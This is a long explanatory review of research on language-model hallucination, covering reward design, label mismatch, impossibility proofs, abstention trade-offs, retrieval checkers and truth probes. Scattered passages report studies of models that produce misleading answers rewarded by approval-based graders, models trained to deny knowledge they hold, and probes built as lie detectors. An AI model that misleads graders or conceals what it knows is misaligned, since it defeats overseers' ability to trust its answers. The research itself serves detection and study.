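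Errors on factual questions are also much easier to detect than a hidden theft. Most questions about birthdays or capitals have recorded answers, and a grader with an answer key can reject a wrong answer however well it is argued. Wen and colleagues had correct answers for all their tasks but deliberately trained on rewards that imitated human judgment. Their result is therefore strong evidence against rewarding approval, but much weaker evidence against rewarding correctness.

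Training on answers alone is harder when no one knows the correct answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that train on easy questions to elicit honest answers to hard ones, along with methods that use no labels. They built datasets with realistic difficulties, such as features more prominent than truth and questions to which the model could give no well-defined answer. No method performed reliably on any of these challenges. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under graders of varying quality, so that developers can later ask it to answer as if for an ideal grader. This would still require the model to extrapolate beyond every grader used in training.

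The vault story doesn't give probes a clear advantage either. A probe trained on human labels is a kind of reporter, and like any reporter trained that way, it may detect what a person would believe instead of what is true, because both fit the labels. When Wen and colleagues tried the probing method that had worked on the planted code vulnerabilities, it did no better than chance at detecting their model's misleading answers. Someone reading internals needs evidence other than the grader's labels to get past the grader's limits.

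### Labels that do not match what the model knows

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that even accurate example answers can teach a model to hallucinate. He made the argument in a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, on 19 April 2023, which Berkeley News published and The Decoder summarised. When a model imitates an example answer in supervised fine-tuning, it learns to state what it knows if it already has the fact, but to answer anyway if it doesn't. The people who write the examples usually can't tell which is happening, because they don't know what the model knows.

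One of Schulman's examples is a question about the name of the *Star Wars* spin-off film about Han Solo. The correct answer is "Solo". Suppose model A has learned this and gives "Solo" a probability of 90%. Model B was trained on text about *Star Wars* but not about this film, so it gives "Solo" a probability of 2% and spreads the rest over other plausible titles.

A trainer now fine-tunes both models on the label "Solo". If the title is a single token, the training penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the label's probability, is about 0.11 for model A and 3.9 for model B. The push on the score for "Solo" is proportional to one minus its probability, which is 0.10 for A and 0.98 for B, so it is nearly ten times as strong for B, the model that doesn't know the answer. B may memorise the title, which does little harm. But if it generalises from many such examples, it learns to supply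 a specific title whether or not it knows one.

Replacing the label with "I don't know" would suit B but teach A to disclaim a fact it holds.

This may also explain why copying a stronger model can be risky. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT has learned facts that the small model hasn't. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) develops this idea and also covers the opposite error, in which the examples train a model to withhold facts it has learned. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) provides direct evidence for the main claim. It varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than the others, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them.

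Schulman's own remedy was reinforcement learning, which is still training on answers. It scores the answer the model itself produces, so its effect depends on the information the model already has. Under the earlier rule with a 3-point penalty for errors, A's expected score for answering is 0.6 points. B's is 0.02 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.92 points even if it chooses "Solo", so B should abstain.

| Training signal | Model A, which knows the title | Model B, which does not |
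|---|---|---|
| Example answer "Solo" | Learns to state a fact it holds | Learns to assert a fact it lacks |
| Example answer "I don't know" | Learns to disclaim a fact it holds | Learns to admit ignorance |
| Reward of 1, 0 or −3 for its own answer | Does best by answering | Does best by abstaining |

The trainer can use the same reward for both models without finding out which one has learned the title. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg made this argument at length in an April 2023 essay. He concluded that supervised training alone can't produce truthful answers to questions that draw on a model's own knowledge, and that some form of reinforcement learning is necessary.

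But reinforcement learning can't reward a model for abstaining if it never abstains, so, as Goldberg notes, developers may have to demonstrate abstention first. Yona and colleagues call this problem the bootstrapping paradox. Base models rarely express doubt, so they need examples of it, but with fixed examples the doubt they learn to express again fails to match what they know. Reinforcement learning could correct these mistakes later, unless the examples have made the model abstain so often that it rarely tries the questions it could answer.

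Developers can also fit the examples to the model without reading its activations. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the example answers in a training set into individual claims. For each claim that required knowledge, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each question twice. They kept a claim if answers to at least two of the questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. The other model then removed the claims that failed this test from the examples, or replaced an example with a refusal if too little was left.

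They used this method to train a small Qwen model and asked it for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 56% of its claims, compared with 36% for a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The new model made 2,561 supported claims, down from the ordinary model's 5,061, while the published percentages imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. It refused to write about 252 of the people, whereas the ordinary model refused for only 4. Almost all of the 252 were people about whom the ordinary model had hallucinated.

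This is good evidence that mismatched labels cause hallucination, and that asking a model questions can reveal much of what it knows. However, 44% of the claims in the remaining biographies were still unsupported, so it is poor evidence that fixing the labels would eliminate hallucination. The mismatched-label argument is a strong objection to fixed demonstrations, but it doesn't show that developers must read the model's internal representations.

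### A missing signal and an ignored signal

The case for looking inside the model depends on whether its activations distinguish its errors from correct answers. Sometimes they don't. If the training data repeatedly gave a misprinted birth year, the model may store and recall that year exactly as it would a true one. In other cases the activations do distinguish the error, but the model gives the wrong answer anyway. For example, it may represent Canberra as Australia's capital but say Sydney because the user insists on it.

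Whether a signal exists and whether the model's answers follow caution or confidence give four combinations.

| Signal of error | The model's answers | Result | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Follow the signal | The model gives its correct answers and withholds its errors | No remedy needed |
| Present | Ignore the signal | The model states errors it could have caught | Rewarding correct answers and honest abstention, or reading or steering the internals |
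| Absent | Confident | Errors look the same as correct answers | New knowledge or a search tool |
| Absent | Cautious | The model withholds right and wrong answers alike | New knowledge; less caution would restore correct answers and errors together |

In practice the signal is often partial, so a single model may show all four patterns on different questions.

The case for looking inside is weak when the model has no internal truth signal. A probe can only detect what the activations contain, and steering can only strengthen a signal that is already there. A researcher who knows the correct answer could edit the misprinted year, but the information would then come from the researcher. Yona and colleagues argue that training has a corresponding limit, because no one can align a model to report errors that it can't represent internally.

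*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) takes this to its limit and argues that language models can't know anything in the relevant sense, so there is no mistaken belief for incentives to correct. If that were true, it would count just as much against looking inside the model, because there would be no knowledge there to read. The claim also fits poorly with evidence that GPT-5-mini abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

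Supporters of probing can answer that a signal may exist even though current probes miss it. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this objection but doubt that a single representation of truth covers every obscure fact. A failed probe is unlikely to settle the dispute, because it could mean that the signal is absent or that the probe is poor.

When a model contains a signal of truth but ignores it, a developer who finds the signal can use it to flag or change an answer without waiting for training to make the connection. But the developer may not have to look deep inside the model. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small Qwen model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. An internal probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, which looks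 like hidden knowledge.

Much of that knowledge was already present in the model's output. The difference between its scores for "YES" and "NO" also separated the conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89, but the scores were biased toward "YES". Correcting that bias with a single number, without a probe, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues distinguish this miscalibration from concealment, where a probe can detect the signal but the output scores don't reflect it, and from absence, where neither shows a signal. On a maze task too long for the model to work out, both the probe and the output scores were close to chance.

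They conclude that only concealment requires internal access. In a larger model with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the output scores was just 0.008. The tasks were artificial tests of reasoning, and the models were small by current standards, so the result may not hold for factual recall in leading models. But the result shows why comparing a probe only with the model's stated answer can exaggerate how much is hidden.

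A model's outputs can also reveal knowledge that it denies having. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they knew it. The most effective methods for recovering it supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model continue. These methods didn't read the model's activations. However, the researchers had planted the information themselves, so knowledge that arises naturally may be harder to recover.

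Even if a model does conceal what it knows, that doesn't prove that training on its answers must fail. Villuri and colleagues compare ways of using a model whose weights stay fixed, whereas further training on answers changes the weights and could connect the concealed signal to the output. To show that developers *must* look inside the model, a critic needs a signal that rewards for answers fail to connect to the output, and that someone can identify without relying on the same inadequate grader. Such a signal is most likely to be found on questions that no one can check, but it is also hardest to confirm there that a probe is detecting truth.

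## The case that neither approach can remove every hallucination

Training on a model's answers and reading its internals can both use only the information the model has. Some researchers argue that this information will always fall short, so hallucination will persist with either approach. They cite mathematical proofs, which some journalists have taken to mean that hallucination can't be stopped, and evidence that models are poor at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. The evidence makes the better case, because most of the proofs don't show that hallucination is inevitable when a model is allowed to abstain.

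### A truth built to defeat every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove that every language model hallucinates on some input. They treat a model as a computable function, meaning a program that takes any text and always finishes with some output, regardless of how it works inside. They also assume a ground truth that assigns exactly one correct output to each input. A model hallucinates, by their definition, if its output still differs from the correct one on some input, however many examples it has trained on.

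The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a table that has a row for every model, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and a column for every possible question. It then defines the correct answers so that model 1 gets question 1 wrong, model 2 gets question 2 wrong, and so on down the diagonal.

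| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | *red* | blue | red |
| Model 2 | blue | *blue* | green |
| Model 3 | red | red | *green* |
| Constructed truth | anything but red | anything but blue | anything but green |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. Each becomes wrong infinitely often if, for every n, the true answer to question n differs from the answers of all the first n models. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on question 5 and on every question after it.

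The argument covers any architecture, training method or prompt. But it shows only that, for each model, one can construct a set of correct answers that the model would fail to match. It gives no reason to think that the real answers to questions about birthdays or capitals resemble such a set. The nearest practical cases are tasks that need more computation than a model can perform. One of Xu and colleagues' examples is listing every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet, and at length 50 there are more than a quadrillion.

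A model that makes infinitely many errors may still make them too rarely to matter. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal proof but point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but users would encounter an error less than once per million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, developers can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as they like. They don't show that anyone could collect that data, and no one could for a birthday that appears in no record.

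Abstention weakens the diagonal argument further. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. If a model answers any question outside its training data, they can still construct a truth under which that answer is wrong, but this need not be the actual truth. For example, a model that says Australia's capital is Canberra would be wrong if the capital were a different city, but its answer is in fact correct.

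### Facts that appear only once

A statistical proof applies more closely to real models because it estimates how often we should expect them to hallucinate. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from any rule. One example, given in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), is that *The Shining* came out in 1977. A model can learn this only from text that states it, whereas it can learn the rules of arithmetic and use them to judge sums it has never seen.

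Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents contain no errors and at most one fact each, and that the model generates statements without a prompt. They also assume that plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, and that nothing in the training data indicates which unseen statements are true. Finally, the model must be calibrated, meaning that statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text with that same probability, on average. This kind of calibration concerns what the model generates, not the confidence it states.

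The proof builds on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If one document is removed from the training data, the remaining documents lack its fact exactly when that fact appeared only once. If 20% of the documents contain such a fact, about 20% of new documents will contain facts that are absent from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore produce unseen statements about 20% of the time. The training data doesn't show which unseen statements are true, and almost all of the possible ones are false, so nearly all of those the model produces will be hallucinations.

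With *n* training documents, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*.

This lower bound on the hallucination rate holds for at least 99% of the training sets one could draw. Suppose there are a million documents, 20% of them contain a fact that appears only once, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. A perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates in at least 0.20 − 0.0003 − 0.007 of its statements, or about 19%.

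Suppose a model only repeats its training data. It never hallucinates, but it gives all of its probability to facts that make up only 80% of real text. Its miscalibration is therefore at least 0.20, and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and Vempala say their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because post-training can reduce it while worsening this kind of calibration. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this trade-off by concentrating a model's probability on facts it had learned well. This made the model miscalibrated, and its hallucination rate fell.

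The bound also does not explain mistakes about facts that appear several times in the training data. Most article titles appear several times because authors and indexes publicise them, so invented references need another explanation, such as a model's limited capacity.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Keeping the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, they prove that a model with any innovation will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem by itself, and giving up calibration helps only if it stops the model from going beyond its data.

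This result depends on the assumption that the training data don't favour some unseen statements over others. Models often produce true sentences that appear nowhere in their training data, such as the answer to a new sum or a conclusion from two known facts. The assumption fails in those cases, so the proof doesn't apply. It still holds for facts such as the birthday of a person whom no training document mentions.

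### Why generating answers is harder than checking them

The 2025 OpenAI paper generalises Kalai and Vempala's result by comparing generating a valid statement with deciding whether a given statement is valid. Deciding should be easier, because a model that generates only valid statements has in effect rejected all the invalid ones.

Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, and suppose the training text contains only valid statements. To use the language model as a checker, accept every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Test the checker on a mixture in which half the statements come from valid text and half are errors chosen at random. If err is the share of errors among the statements the model generates, and err_check is the share of the mixture that the checker misjudges, then

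err ≥ 2 × err_check − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their actual frequency in valid text.

Twice err_check equals the share of possible errors that the checker accepts plus the share of valid text that it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates accepted errors with a probability at least as large as the first share. Calibration means that the model's probability of generating a rejected statement is within *δ* of the second share. Valid statements account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, and the rest must go to errors. Adding the probabilities of accepted and rejected errors gives the bound.

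If the checker misjudges 10% of the mixture, the model therefore generates errors at least 20% of the time, minus the two corrections. Errors can come from a model's design as well as from missing facts. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s, predict each word from the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so its prediction is the same whether the sentence began with "she" or "he". On an equal mix of the two versions, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. A better model would remove this error, but no architecture can supply a birthday that is missing from the data.

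For birthdays, the paper derives a bound that includes questions and allows "I don't know" as a valid response. Suppose 20% of a billion training examples give a birthday that appears only once. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the corrections come to about one percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated base model must give a wrong date at least 19% of the time. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm that errs no more than about 20% of the time, so the bound is nearly exact under these assumptions. The older bound would be useless here because its third term would be 300/364, or 0.82, far larger than 0.20.

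Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. If the model gives the accepted statements as a group too much or too little probability, multiplying all their probabilities by a common factor and rescaling the rest would lower the training penalty, so training tends to make that correction. Post-training does not tend to keep *δ* small. When a model learns to abstain instead of guessing, *δ* becomes large, and the bound no longer rules out a model that makes no errors.

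### The cost of never being wrong

Another line of proofs concerns how much of the truth a model can cover. It began in 2024, when Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan posed a question (summarised by Das and Srivastava) about a learner that sees valid examples from an unknown language and gets no feedback on errors. The learner can't always identify the language, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can eventually produce new examples that are all valid.

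For example, the numbers 8, 16 and 24 fit the rules "even numbers", "multiples of 4" and "multiples of 8". A learner that continues only with multiples of 8, such as 32 and 40, is right under all three rules. But if the actual rule is "even numbers", it will never produce valid numbers such as 6.

According to the OpenAI paper, Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas proved in 2025 that for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Avoiding invalid outputs is called consistency, and covering the full range is called breadth. Yona and colleagues write that reducing hallucination below a critical level requires a drastic loss of diversity.

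The result allows for a model that never hallucinates, but it limits how much that model can generate. It applies most directly to pretraining, where the model is trained only on examples to imitate. Output training also provides feedback on which of the model's answers are wrong, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan's setting lacks.

### What remains when a model may abstain

The table shows how abstention affects each proof.

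| Result | If the model may abstain |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: some truth defeats every model | Fails if the model always abstains. If it answers anything new, some possible truth makes it wrong, though perhaps not the actual one. |
| Kalai and Vempala: calibrated models invent facts | Fails, because a model that abstains instead of inventing is no longer calibrated to its training text. |
| OpenAI: generating is harder than checking | Fails for the same reason, even though the proof counts "I don't know" as valid. |
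| Das and Srivastava: going beyond the data causes errors | Holds for any model that still states arbitrary facts it has never seen. |
| Kalavasis and colleagues: consistency costs breadth | Holds, because every abstention gives up some breadth. |

Reading a model's internals doesn't remove the remaining limits. A probe can detect only what the activations contain, and they can't contain a birthday that the model was never given. The diagonal proof also applies to a model combined with a probe, because the combination is still a computable program. Das and Srivastava's result holds regardless of what happens inside the model.

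A probe might still help by detecting that a fact is unfamiliar, so that the model can abstain. But output training could teach the model to abstain in the same cases. The proofs therefore don't favour either approach. They also don't settle whether a real model can recognise which of its answers are wrong, so that has to be measured.

### How well models separate their errors from their truths

Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more accurate mostly by learning more facts, and much less by becoming better at recognising which facts they lack. They conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate all their correct answers from their errors, a shortfall they call a discrimination gap.

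Their main evidence is a review of published AUROC values. On realistic factual questions, most methods for predicting whether an answer is correct score between 0.70 and 0.85. The review cites the average of 0.79 for semantic entropy and a study of medical questions in which GPT-4 reached at most 0.79. In another study, GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies, a task that depends on obscure facts.

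To show the downside of such values, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for the right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions that resembled published results. They then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining downside would come from poor discrimination. Finally, they raised the confidence threshold for answering until only 5% of all questions got a wrong answer.

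An AUROC of 0.71 meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. At 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached 0.95. No method they found came close to 0.95 on questions that require factual knowledge. The table applies these results to 100 questions.

| AUROC | Correct answers withheld | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | Share of given answers that are wrong |
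|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0% | 75 | 25 | 25% |
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 5 | 12% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 54 | 5 | 8% |
| 0.95 | under 5% | over 71 | 5 | under 7% |

The last column shows that the 5% target is less strict than it sounds, because it counts errors as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. If no more than 5% of the *given* answers could be wrong, the model would have to withhold about 97% of its correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71, under the same two distributions. That figure depends heavily on the assumed distributions at the top of the confidence scale, but it illustrates how quickly the share of correct answers withheld can rise as the target becomes stricter.

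The simulation illustrates the problem but doesn't measure any particular model. Two methods with the same AUROC can lose very different numbers of correct answers for the same reduction in errors, and Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers plot the full trade-off instead of relying on AUROC alone. Real models can do better than the simulated one. When Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare two of its own answers, it made about two thirds fewer errors but lost about 14% of its correct answers. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, the same reduction in errors would remove more than a third of the correct answers. But Gemini still answered 9% of all questions wrongly after the check, and removing those errors would probably sacrifice more correct answers per error, because they include errors that the model repeats consistently.

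Many of the AUROC values also come from old models, so they don't show that the gap is permanent. Yona and colleagues offer other evidence that it is, including an experiment in which researchers trained a model to confess when it had deliberately broken a rule. The training didn't make the model confess to hallucinations, and Yona and colleagues infer that it had no internal record of these errors to report. The result is also consistent with the model having a record that this training failed to connect to its answers.

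Proponents of this view don't think better probes would be enough. They doubt that one representation of truth covers every obscure fact, because probes perform poorly on new kinds of question. But they accept that searching for such a representation could reduce the drawbacks of abstaining.

This reply is only partly convincing. A model could recognise its errors from several weaker cues, such as an unfamiliar name or a failed attempt at recall, instead of a single representation of truth, and different cues could work for different facts. The published AUROC values measure how well the methods tried so far use these cues, so the best possible method may do better. The reply is much stronger for falsehoods that the model learned as facts, such as a repeatedly misprinted birth year, because there may be no cue for even the best probe to find.

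### Wording that matches the model's own uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose that a model should answer and express the uncertainty it actually has, instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. They call this faithful uncertainty. Doctors do something similar when they distinguish a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis that still needs testing.

They define a model's confidence in an answer by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers contradict it:

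confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / all new answers).

A response is faithful to the extent that its decisiveness matches the model's confidence. Decisiveness is an estimate of how likely the claim would seem to a reader who judged by the wording alone. Suppose a model says a bridge opened in 1931, and 4 of 10 further answers give another year, so its confidence is 0.6. If it says "The bridge opened in 1931", a reader might put the chance at 0.95, which leaves a gap of 0.35. "It was probably 1931, but I'm not certain" might convey about 0.6, which would close the gap.

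This proposal is attractive because it doesn't require the model to distinguish its correct answers from its errors. The model in the earlier example, which assigned 60% confidence to each of its 100 answers, could avoid its 40 errors only by withholding its 60 correct answers too. If it hedges all 100 instead, users get the 60 correct answers with a warning that any of the 100 could be wrong.

Current models are poor at matching their wording to their confidence. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means the two are unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. But developers could train for this without an answer key, because repeated sampling already gives the target. This output training would avoid the problem of graders who don't know the truth. Yona and colleagues also cite promising results from prompting and from steering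 internal representations, so the proposal doesn't depend on either side of the dispute being right.

Training could still go wrong by teaching a model to hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure name, without using its own confidence. The model might also need to explain why it is uncertain, since "I don't remember" and "it depends what you mean" call for different responses from the user.

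Faithful uncertainty also does not remove confident mistakes. If the model gives the same misprinted birth year every time, its confidence is 1, and stating the wrong year without a hedge is faithful. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can correct them, but they are still hallucinations by this report's definition. The proposal also leaves some of the work to the user, who still has to find out which 40 of 100 hedged answers are wrong.

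### Whether models represent truth at all

A more radical argument is that language models contain nothing that could be true or false. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) develops the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that nothing in a model corresponds to a proposition such as "the capital of France is Paris". The paper argues that a model represents the meanings of words by their relations to other words. But only whole propositions can be true or false, so a model that doesn't represent them can't use truth to guide what it generates. Cleaning up the training data wouldn't be enough, because the model would still have no way to record that a particular proposition is true.

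As a remedy, the paper proposes a new kind of model in which each basic, independent proposition has its own vector, or list of numbers. According to the paper, systems that look up answers on the web are ineffective because they leave the model's representations unchanged. No production model works in the proposed way, and there would be vastly more basic propositions than the roughly 50,000 tokens that current models handle.

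The argument does not establish that a model without a *dedicated* representation has no usable one. *Language Without Propositions* itself accepts that current models represent propositions in a form spread over many vectors. Such a form may be hard to edit cleanly, but it can still guide answers. For example, the models that Zucchet and colleagues trained answered questions about particular people in wordings they hadn't seen used for those people.

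In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Richard Ackermann and Simeon Emanuilov argue that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, must always produce a continuation and can't detect when it lacks the facts. On their view, only a system outside the model can decide whether a claim is true. But "I don't know" is also a continuation, and a model can learn when to produce it. They reply that the model would only be copying a pattern. Even so, copying that pattern prevents hallucinations if the model does it mostly when it would otherwise have been wrong.

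### What looking things up can and can't fix

Ackermann and Emanuilov built such an outside system, which they describe in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). The program checks claims before users see them. It turns each claim into a triple, such as a river, the relation "has mouth" and a place. It then looks for the triple in a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the same form, and applies rules such as "a river's source is higher than its mouth". If a claim fails these checks, the system abstains.

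They tested it on questions about American rivers, with a graph of about 118,000 triples. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 50.1% of the questions correctly on its own and 89.5% when it could retrieve relevant passages. The system with the checker got 89.1% right. It gave no false answers to questions that the graph couldn't support, and it abstained only when appropriate. On 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which, the results were almost the same.

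Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to say "I don't know" to questions it had answered wrongly, but only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate. They concluded that training can't teach a model to abstain reliably. But the model was very small, and the supervised fine-tuning didn't reward correct answers and honest abstention, so the experiment is a weak test of whether such rewards could teach a model to abstain reliably.

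The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look. Ackermann and Emanuilov count an abstention as appropriate when the graph doesn't support the claim, which is the same rule the checker uses to abstain, so success is largely built into the definition. They ran each test once and assumed that the system always extracted claims correctly. A language model had filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, including some river measurements. If one of these values was wrong, the checker would approve the error as a fact.

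Within its domain, the checker is a practical version of the OpenAI paper's program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise abstains. It can eliminate false answers to the extent that the list is correct and covers the question. This counts as elimination only for a narrow range of questions, and someone has to make sure the list is correct.

Search engines cover far more questions, but their sources are less reliable and the model has to interpret what it finds. Ackermann and Emanuilov cite a study in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated in 17–33% of cases despite retrieving documents. The OpenAI paper adds that search doesn't correct a model's miscalculations, and that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

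Retrieval nevertheless changes the problem. Xu and colleagues state that their theorem about individual models doesn't apply once a model gets information about the truth from outside its training examples. Kalai and Vempala argue that even a database built only from the training data can help, because a model with limited capacity may fail to store some of that data.

Yona and colleagues describe the result as exchanging a storage problem for a control problem. The model no longer has to store every fact, but it has to determine when to search, whether the results are good enough, and what to do if they contradict what it has stored. All of these decisions depend on how well it can estimate whether its own answers are correct. Selective search is therefore least likely to catch confident mistakes. If the model searches only when its confidence is low, it will never look up the misprinted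 birth year, because its confidence in that year is high.

A developer can avoid that decision by making the system search for every claim, though this takes more time and computation. The search will then correct the misprinted year if it finds a reliable source with the right one and the model uses that source instead of its memory. If the source it finds has the same misprint, the search will confirm the error.

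## Do models carry an internal signal of truth?

Since at least 2022, researchers have searched, mostly with probes, for a difference between the activations behind a model's correct answers and those behind its errors, and they have usually found one. It is less clear whether the difference represents truth or something that often accompanies truth, such as a familiar subject. It is also unclear how much a probe can detect that asking the model the same question several times would not reveal.

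### How a linear probe works

A researcher starts with statements that people have already labelled, such as "Paris is the capital of France" (true) and "Rome is the capital of Spain" (false). The researcher runs each one through the model and records the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the statement. In a model with 7 or 8 billion weights, this gives a list of about 4,000 numbers. Each statement becomes a point in a space with about 4,000 dimensions, and a linear probe is a flat boundary that separates the true points from the false ones. It computes

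*p* = σ(θ · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *h* is the list of activations and θ is a list of weights of the same length. To compute θ · *h*, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into *p*, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the statement is true. Fitting the probe means adjusting θ and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The fitted θ is the direction in which true and false statements differ, and *b* sets the threshold.

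Suppose there were only two activations, with θ = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. A statement with activations (1.5, 0.5) gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so *p* is 0.82 and the probe classifies it as true. A statement with activations (0.5, 1) gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so *p* is 0.27 and the probe classifies it as false.

The last step is to test the probe on statements it has not seen, because a probe with 4,000 weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred statements, even a random one. A high score on new statements shows that the activations contain information related to the labels. If the new statements are also about a new topic, a high score shows that the probe isn't relying on something specific to the old one. The probe may still have found a property that only correlates with truth in both sets of statements. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers.

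### The first probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, presented early evidence that a model's activations can reveal whether a statement is true, including statements the model generates. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell studied two models with about 7 billion weights, compared five layers ranging from the middle of each model to its end, and trained the classifier on five topics before testing it on a sixth.

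In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already tried to find a model's internal signal of truth without using labels. This would avoid the problem in the vault story, where a reporter trained on human labels may learn to predict what people believe. Their method relies on the logical rule that the answer to a clear question can't be both "yes" and "no".

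For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word was used. If the probe gives the two texts probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, its loss is

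[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²,

averaged over all questions. The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises indecision. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25.

This probe was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested what happened when they put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed at 82–84%. Supporters of reading internals hope for this kind of result, but most of the models tested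 were not misled by the wrong examples. The method also doesn't determine which of its two groups is the true one, and the reported scores use whichever assignment fits better.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a straight line in activation space. Their probe's direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

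Pretraining text isn't labelled true or false, so it isn't obvious why a model would develop such a direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model could develop one if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, because detecting which kind a text contains would help the model predict it. A one-layer model trained on data with this property quickly memorised individual facts. Over a much longer period, it then learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions. Experiments on full-sized pretrained models fitted the same pattern.

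### What a probe may detect instead of truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods on LLaMA 30b, one from Azaria and Mitchell and one from Burns and colleagues. Both "fail to generalize in very basic ways", according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that such methods would probably not find a model's beliefs even if it had some.

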